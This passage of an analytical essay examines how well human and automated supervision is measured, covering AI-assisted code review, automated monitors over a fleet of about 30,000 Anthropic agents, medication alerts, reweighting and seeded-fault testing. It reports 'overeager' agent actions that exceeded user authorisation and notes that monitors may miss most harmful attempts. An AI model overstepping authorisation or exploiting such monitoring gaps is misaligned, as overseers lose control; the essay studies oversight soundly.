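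However, the evidence for success, such as passing tests, saved code or a satisfied user, came from the session itself. Code with a silent defect like those in the programming experiment passes the tests, so a session that produced it could count as a success. The classifier also judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A session that went well for other reasons may have made the user look more expert.

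### Flat revert rates at a company that doubled its output

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied code review among 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The researchers were from outside the company, which took no part in the analysis. They examined 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before anyone merges them into the product.

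In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with the help of AI. By April 2026, the average active developer was writing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early-2025 baseline of 21.2. The number of people reviewing code grew more slowly than the number of changes, and review itself changed:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
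|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 by the end. The number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99, while the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65. People were therefore doing more substantive reviewing, but it covered a much smaller share of pull requests.

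Despite this, the usual measures of quality barely changed. The merge rate fell from 91 to 85 per cent, which He and colleagues regard as essentially flat. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly.

A steady revert rate could mean either that review remained sound, with automated reviewers catching faults in changes that people no longer read, or that more faults got through and nobody has found them yet. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 changes are faulty and developers find and revert half of them. The revert rate is then 2 per cent. If the number of faulty changes doubled to 80 and developers found and reverted only a quarter, the rate would still be 2 per cent, but 60 faulty changes would remain in the product instead of 20.

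Some of the other evidence is reassuring. In the two weeks after an AI-labelled change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the company's code. But bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, and the researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes addressed old defects or new ones written by AI. Developers may also fix a fault with another change instead of reverting the original.

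He and colleagues reasonably conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but that they can't rule out some loss of quality. A flat revert rate is weak evidence about review because people have to notice a fault before they can revert it, and they were looking at a smaller share of the code.

Approvals without comment are ambiguous too, because a reviewer who reads a change carefully and finds nothing wrong can leave the same record as one who never opened it. AI-labelled changes took about 20 per cent longer from first human review to merge, but the extra time could reflect closer reading or a longer queue.

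Evidence from open-source projects is similarly mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people working with AI closed without explicit review, and that contributors with little ownership of the code got theirs approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. Yet *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Both findings can be true if reviewers look at fewer changes but discuss each of those for longer. In that case, an average over only the reviewed changes would make supervision look stronger than it was.

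### Thirty thousand agents at once

At the company studied by He and colleagues, a person could still have looked at every change. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents at a time were doing research and engineering work on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. They made more than a billion decisions that month. Reviewing each one for five seconds would take about 1.4 million hours, or roughly 8,700 people working full time for a month.

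An automated monitor therefore checks actions before the agents carry them out, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system examines activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of the highest-priority cases reach a human.

Most control measures assume that one person is assigned to one machine. Takeover time can be measured only if someone is responsible for taking over, and gaze only if that person has something to look at. For most of these 30,000 agents, there may be nobody watching when something goes wrong. Researchers could measure the reviewer of the 50 cases, but the result would provide little evidence about control of the whole fleet.

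Suppose the monitors flag 90 per cent of harmful transcripts, the automated review passes half of those to a person, and the person recognises the problem in 95 per cent of the ones they see. The reviewer would look excellent, but a person would recognise the problem in only 43 per cent of all harmful transcripts. The company could raise that figure more by improving the selection of cases than by finding a more attentive reviewer.

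The block rate is as ambiguous as a user's approval rate. One block in 47,000 could mean that the agents almost never try anything harmful, or that the monitor misses most of their harmful attempts. The usual measures don't cover the people who set the monitor's thresholds and decide how many cases humans read, though these people probably have more influence over the agents than the person reading the cases.

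### Medication alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have a much longer record of people answering prompts on a screen. Prescribing software warns clinicians about allergies, drug interactions and unsuitable doses, and clinicians can override the warnings. In this case the software checks the person instead of the person checking the software. But here too, one click lets an action go ahead, and there is no steering force or moving traffic to signal danger.

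Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, studied 157,483 alerts. Prescribers overrode 52.6 per cent of them. Reviewers then judged whether a sample of the overrides was appropriate, and found that on average 53 per cent were. The average conceals a remarkable difference between two types of alert:

| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
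|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77.4% | 92% |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% |

This is a real case like that of the two users who both approve 93 per cent. Prescribers overrode the two types of alert almost equally often, but they were usually right to override allergy alerts and usually wrong to override kidney-function alerts. A hospital that tried to reduce overrides of both types would mostly be discouraging sound decisions about allergies.

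Overrides were more common among hospital inpatients. In a 2018 study by some of the same researchers, *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, clinicians overrode 73 per cent of alerts about allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs. Reviewers judged about 60 per cent of the overrides appropriate. Wong, Amato and colleagues (2018) followed overrides in intensive care in *Prospective evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support over-rides in the intensive care unit*. Reviewers judged about 82 per cent appropriate, and actual or potential harm from the drug was about six times as common after inappropriate overrides as after appropriate ones. The reviewers' judgements were therefore related to harm, which override counts alone had not shown.

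Chart reviews are possible because a patient's chart contains information that the click record lacks, such as kidney tests, earlier reactions and what happened after the prescription. But reviewers can't tell from overrides how often clinicians obeyed an alert they should have ignored, or how many dangerous prescriptions triggered no alert.

### Which actions were wrong

Usage logs are good evidence of habits. They can show that a quarter of sessions start with the prompts off, which a laboratory study would miss because the experimenter chooses the settings. Researchers can also use logs to follow people for months without an observer in the room. But a click doesn't show whether the user read the request first, and a log that ends with the session can't show whether the code later failed.

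The most important missing evidence is an independent record of which actions were wrong, and even the developer has few such records. To test the classifier behind auto mode, Anthropic used 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents but only 52 real cases of "overeager" behaviour, in which an agent went beyond what the user had authorised. The classifier missed 17 per cent of the overeager cases, or about nine.

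Those 52 cases can't show how many such actions the employees missed, because the cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. If an employee approved a harmful action and nobody noticed afterwards, it never entered the collection. Researchers face the same problem when they look for difficult driving situations only among times when drivers took over.

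Anthropic came closer to recording outcomes by having a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, and the grader was a model rather than somebody who knew what the user wanted.

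The comparison also depends on how many sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode. If they flagged 1 per cent of manual sessions and 3 per cent of auto-mode sessions, 0.063 per cent of all manual sessions and 0.072 per cent of all auto-mode sessions would have a flagged serious harm, which reverses the ranking. Even with the true flagging rates, both figures would leave out harmful sessions that the systems didn't flag. To count those, someone would have to examine a random sample of unflagged sessions or plant known faults, as in a seeded test.

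## Ways to check a measure in the deployed system

Recordings of everyday driving show how people ordinarily behave, but they almost never contain a failure. A statistical method called reweighting can combine them with simulator experiments, which contain many failures but change how people behave between them. In some kinds of work, researchers could also plant known faults and count how many of them people catch. Regulators can require manufacturers to keep collecting data after a system goes on sale.

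### Reweighting laboratory results

Reweighting takes people's responses from the laboratory and their habits from the field. Suppose an experiment measures how often drivers respond in time to a failure when they are attentive and when they are distracted, and cameras in ordinary cars record how often drivers are in each state. The estimate for ordinary driving is then a sum over the driver states z:

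P_field(timely response) = Σ P(timely | z) × P_field(z)

P(timely | z) is the share of timely responses in a given state and comes from the laboratory. P_field(z) is how often drivers are in that state in ordinary use. In an invented example, drivers respond in time 98 per cent of the time when attentive and 80 per cent when distracted:

| Time spent distracted | Calculation | Late or missing responses |
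|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% | 2.9% |
| 30% | 0.70 × 2% + 0.30 × 20% | 7.4% |

If the experimenter had distracted the drivers in half of the runs, the simulator average would have been 11 per cent, which matches neither the distracted nor the undistracted runs.

Reweighting can also predict that two designs will change places on the road. Suppose design A works better for attentive drivers and design B for distracted ones:

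| Late or missing responses | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| When attentive | 1% | 3% |
| When distracted | 30% | 15% |
| Overall, with 5% distraction | 2.5% | 3.6% |
| Overall, with 30% distraction | 9.7% | 6.6% |

The weights should describe drivers at the moments when failures happen. If the automation fails mostly at roadworks and drivers put their phones down before roadworks, an estimate based on their average distraction would be too pessimistic.

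### When reweighting works

*External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) sets out when researchers can apply a causal result from one population to another, which it calls transportability. In one example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older on average. They can take the effect at each age from the trial and weight it by the share of New Yorkers who are that age, using the same kind of sum as above. This is valid only if people of the same age respond the same way in both cities.

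That assumption can fail if the researchers recorded only a stand-in for age, such as language proficiency. A New Yorker and an Angeleno with the same proficiency may differ in age, and so respond differently to the treatment.

Gaze has the same weakness when it is used as a proxy for readiness. Suppose that 95 per cent of the simulator drivers who are looking at the road expect trouble and respond in time 99 per cent of the time. The other 5 per cent rely on the car and respond in time 79 per cent of the time. Together, these drivers respond in time 98 per cent of the time, as in the first example. After six months of ownership, half of the drivers who are looking at the road might rely on the car, and their combined rate would fall to 89 per cent. With 30 per cent distraction, the true rate of late or missing responses would be 13.7 per cent, but reweighting by gaze would still give 7.4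 per cent. The crashes of Volvo drivers who were looking at the obstacle suggest that such an error could be large.

Pearl and Bareinboim also consider a variable that the treatment itself changes, in which case the weights have to come from people in the target population who receive the treatment. Automation changes drivers' level of distraction, so the weights should come from driving with the automation on rather than from all driving.

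Reweighting also fails if a state that occurs in the field never occurred in the laboratory. *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (2021) explains that researchers cannot adjust for a characteristic that completely separates the study from the target, such as hospital type when they apply results from teaching hospitals to community clinics. Similarly, if everyone in the simulator is a first-time user, reweighting cannot make the sample represent people who have owned the car for a year.

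*Transportability without positivity* (2023) reviews two common responses to this problem. Researchers can restrict the target population to people like those in the study, but this no longer answers the original question. Or they can leave the characteristic out of the adjustment, which is safe only if it introduces little or no bias. The paper proposes using a simulation model to supply the missing information. For drivers, the model could describe how trust delays responses, but the result would depend on the model's assumptions about trust.

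Without such a model, researchers can still give a range. Suppose drivers are drowsy 2 per cent of the time, distracted 30 per cent and attentive 68 per cent, and nobody has tested drowsy drivers. The two tested states contribute 7.4 percentage points of late or missing responses. Drowsy drivers add between 0 points, if they always respond in time, and 2 points, if they never do, so the total is between 7.4 and 9.4 per cent. If drivers were drowsy 20 per cent of the time and attentive only 50 per cent, the range would be 7 to 27 per cent, which is too wide to be much use.

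### Fictional threats at airports

Airports have long tested security screeners during their ordinary work. With threat image projection, a scanner inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener presses a button to report it, the system reveals that the item was fictional, and the screener checks the bag again without the inserted image. The idea predates airport screening. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace its basic principles to a 1964 text by Donald Broadbent.

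In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Fictional items appeared in 2.9 per cent of bags, and screeners knew the system was measuring their performance.

The researchers first asked how many tests it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. They calculated the reliability of the scores, which is the share of the variation that reflects real differences between people rather than chance. About 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough to compare groups. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 when the result has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, and that took 214 tests on average.

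The tests became less informative over time. Reaching a reliability of 0.7 took 93 tests in the first half-year and 189 in the eighth half-year. By then, screeners were catching more of the fictional items, so their scores differed less. They may have become more skilled or begun to recognise the images, but the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Buser and colleagues checked whether the scores reflected the detection of real objects by comparing them with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through in their bags. The odds of passing a covert test were about one and a half times as high for each additional standard deviation in a screener's projection score. This is good evidence that the scores help to identify better screeners, but they are not an estimate of how many real threats screeners catch, because screeners caught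 a larger share of fictional items than of smuggled ones. An earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite found that about a third of projected images looked unrealistic.

The airport's data also lacked usable records of false alarms, so a screener could have scored high partly by being readier to press the button. Some systems project images of whole bags, including harmless ones, so they can also measure false alarms. An earlier study, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005), recommends pooling enough data for statistical analysis and using a large library of threats that represents what screeners have to find.

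### Planting faults in a software agent's work

A company could adapt this method to people who supervise software agents. It could mix a request the user should refuse, such as one to delete files outside the project, into an agent's ordinary permission requests. If the user approved it, the software would not run the command and would display a notice that the request was a test. For code review, the company could plant a silent defect in a proposed change and block the merge until someone removed the defect.

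The tests should include sound requests that look suspicious, to measure false alarms. The company should also check why a reviewer rejected a faulty change, since a reviewer who objected only to a variable name has not found the defect. After the planted fault is removed, the reviewer should check the change again, because finding one fault may lead people to assume the rest is sound. Buser and colleagues report a similar concern about screeners who relax once the system shows that no fictional item is present.

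An approval rate cannot show whether a user refuses the right requests, but seeded tests can, given enough of them. To estimate a miss rate of about 10 per cent to within 3 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, a company needs this many seeded faults:

n = 1.96² × 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.03² ≈ 384

Someone who answers 50 requests a day, 1 per cent of them seeded with faults, sees one seeded fault every two working days and would need more than three years to see 384. A team of 40 could see that many in about four weeks, but the result would be a team average. It would also be less precise than the formula indicates, because the formula applies to independent responses and one person's responses tend to resemble each other.

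Seeding also makes faults more common, which makes people more likely to catch them. Suppose one real request in 1,000 is harmful and the company adds ten harmful requests per 1,000, making faults about eleven times as common. In the signal detection model, an ideal observer with a sensitivity (d′) of 2, for whom a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, would miss 56 per cent of faults without seeding and 15 per cent with it. A company that seeded faults for a month and then stopped could therefore badly underestimate how many faults its staff missed afterwards.

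If the seeding never stopped, 15 per cent would be the right figure, because the higher fault rate would be part of the deployed system. Airports use threat image projection in this way, partly because people tend to miss rare targets. A large provider could instead spread 384 seeded faults over 3.84 million requests, which would raise the fault rate only from 0.10 to 0.11 per cent.

People may also learn to recognise tests. If a third of the seeded faults are obvious tests that everyone catches, and people catch 70 per cent of the realistic ones, the measured rate is 80 per cent. Faults written by a single language model might share a recognisable style, so a company would need to use several sources and replace old faults regularly. It could also copy real faults that reached customers, though these would over-represent the kinds that reviewers miss.

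Conditionally automated cars issue takeover requests in ordinary use, for example before a tunnel or roadworks, so researchers can measure real owners' takeover times without staging a failure. Switching off the steering in a customer's car would be unsafe, and a harmless substitute, such as a light that the driver must acknowledge, would measure only whether drivers notice the light. Partially automated cars that fail silently don't provide these takeover times, because they issue no request.

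### What the rules for partially automated cars require

United Nations vehicle regulations set common conditions for approving cars. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) applies to partial automation, and its original version has been in force since September 2024. It requires cars to monitor both the driver's hands and gaze, and sets time limits for their warnings. If a driver looks away at more than 10 km/h and does not look back, the car has to respond by the following times at the latest:

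| Time after looking away | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| 5 s | Ask the driver to look at the road |
| 8 s | Repeat the request more strongly, with sound or vibration |
| 13 s | Tell the driver to take control |
| 18 s | Begin its response to an unavailable driver, which brings the car to a stop |

The first request to put hands back on the wheel must come within 5 seconds, or within 10 if the car can confirm that the driver is watching the road.

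These limits don't make gaze a valid measure of control. The Volvo drivers who watched the obstacle until they hit it would have met the gaze requirement. According to the regulation, monitoring systems detect physical signs of disengagement and cannot currently assess cognitive disengagement directly. A look at the road can also count as renewed attention after as little as 0.2 seconds if that is enough for the situation, although manufacturers must have a strategy for repeated short glances away.

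Manufacturers also specify which areas count as relevant to driving, though the dashboard and instrument panel never count in this assessment. Two manufacturers could therefore report different rates of inattention for identical behaviour. This leaves the authorities that approve cars with much to decide. TNO's *Safe co-drivership with AVs requires advanced Human-Vehicle Interaction and Driver Monitoring Systems* (2024) notes that national authorities face the challenge of turning abstract guidelines into concrete specifications.

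After approval, the manufacturer must notify the authority as soon as practical of any collision it becomes aware of that caused an injury needing medical assistance or set off safety devices such as airbags, if the system was on at the time or in the previous five seconds. It must also report at least once a year on:

- known collisions of this kind
- the number of equipped cars and the distance driven with the system
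- how often cars began the response to an unavailable driver
- how often the system switched itself off, and why
- the share of distance driven with the driver's chosen speed limit above the one the system had determined

The required list does not include how long drivers look away, how quickly they answer warnings, or how often they correct the automation. Authorities therefore might not receive the weights for the reweighting formula or evidence that drivers catch failures. They can agree with the manufacturer on additional data, and Germany and the United Kingdom proposed changes to the reporting requirements in 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs' negotiation tracker, *UN Regulation No. 171*.

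The rules are changing faster than evidence about them accumulates. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2025), which includes later meeting reports, records that in January 2026 China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway raised a similar question. The head of the drafting group replied that new versions added uses and were not meant to correct safety problems. The working party said it would welcome safety data, then sent the next version to a vote in June 2026. An April 2026 proposal described by GlobalAutoRegs would allow cars to omit requests for hands on the wheel on motorway-like roads at up to 130 km/h. A drop in these requests would then not show whether drivers had become more attentive.

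### Ten seconds to take over

Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, a form of conditional automation. If the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request, the car must keep driving for at least ten seconds before it starts a manoeuvre to bring itself to a safe stop, except after a severe failure. The introduction to the regulation, in a copy published by MarkLines, adds that non-driving activities on built-in screens must stop as soon as the request begins. This requirement doesn't cover handheld phones, although handheld devices slow takeovers considerably.

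The regulation dates from June 2020, when most research on takeovers had been done in simulators. Ten seconds is far longer than the average takeover time in the experiments that Zhang and colleagues pooled, but such averages don't show that ten seconds is the right number.

Drivers can also start driving before they are ready. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite on-road research in which drivers' visual attention to the road took at least 15 seconds to return to its level in normal manual driving. Ten seconds may therefore be long enough for drivers to put their hands on the wheel but too short for them to regain their usual attention.

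The original regulation limited these systems to 60 km/h, or 167 metres in ten seconds. Amendments in force since January 2023 allow up to 130 km/h, or 361 metres in ten seconds. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021) records that these amendments also introduced specifications for data collection. To test the ten-second limit, regulators would need the full distribution of owners' response times and data on how well they drove for at least the next 15 seconds. But there may be few owners to study, since Bazilinskyy and colleagues report that some manufacturers have paused their conditional automation because of limited demand, high costs and the narrow conditions in which it works.

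### Assessing drivers and cars continuously

Calvert and Zgonnikov (2025), in *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles*, argue that authorities should start testing drivers and vehicles together, and more than once. They draw on a workshop with 11 experts from research, industry and government. Participants proposed regular driver assessments that change as the software changes, along with modular training similar to other professionals' continuing education. They also wanted safety certification to cover every software update that affects how a car behaves.

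The case for certifying updates is strong, because an update can change what drivers have to do after they have learned to use the car. The workshop provides expert opinion rather than evidence that repeated assessment works, and its effectiveness probably depends on where drivers are assessed. Participants worried that people drive less safely once they have a licence than they do in the examination, and a yearly simulator test would have the same problem.

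Bazilinskyy and colleagues had eight professional driving assessors use a car in real traffic jams that appeared to drive itself but was driven by a hidden person. The assessors could look away from the road but generally stayed attentive. They were experts on a short trip, thinking aloud for a researcher, so their behaviour is useful for defining good supervision but not for predicting what owners do.

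Assessment during everyday driving would avoid this problem but would require cars to record their drivers. Gaze data could interest insurers, employers or the police, and camera footage also shows passengers. Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to inform drivers about privacy management, which is less than giving them a choice. A car could calculate the share of time its driver spends looking away and send only the totals, which would be enough for reweighting, but researchers would then have no video to check whether the car had classified glances correctly.

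An employer might also use seeded tests at work to punish individuals. The programmer who meets a seeded fault every two days would have about ten results after a month. If these tests distinguished between people as well as the airport's did, ten results would have a reliability of about 0.19, so roughly four-fifths of the variation in scores would be due to chance. Employers should therefore use short runs of tests only to assess teams or designs.

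These checks would also take considerable time and resources. If each seeded code change took 15 minutes to review, 384 of them would take 96 hours, and reviewing the same number of sound changes for comparison would take another 96. Driver assessments would need staff, equipment and time from every owner. Calvert and Zgonnikov do not discuss who would pay for them or who would be allowed to see the results.

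### Matching the method to the problem

The methods differ in which of the four ways of failing to transfer they can detect or repair:

| Problem | Reweighting | Seeded tests | Monitoring in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value changes | Corrects it only if a different mix of states is the cause | Measure the new catch rate directly | Can measure takeover times where cars issue requests |
| The ranking changes | Predicts it only if a different mix of states is the cause | Can compare designs if users are assigned at random | Can compare designs, but their users may differ |
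| The link to control weakens | Cannot detect it | Show whether the indicator separates caught from missed faults | Needs a record of failures that people missed as well as those they caught |
| The measure has no counterpart | Does not help | Provide a new measure | Helps only if designers record something suitable |

Partially automated cars are the hardest case, because a weakened link between gaze and control matters most there and researchers can't plant faults on public roads. Instead, they could recruit people who have owned such a car for six months and stage one unexpected failure for each on a test track. The owners would bring real habits and expectations, although they would know they were in a study. With one surprise per person, estimating a 10 per cent miss rate to within 3 points would take about 384 owners, more than three times as many drivers as in the three Volvo experiments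 combined.
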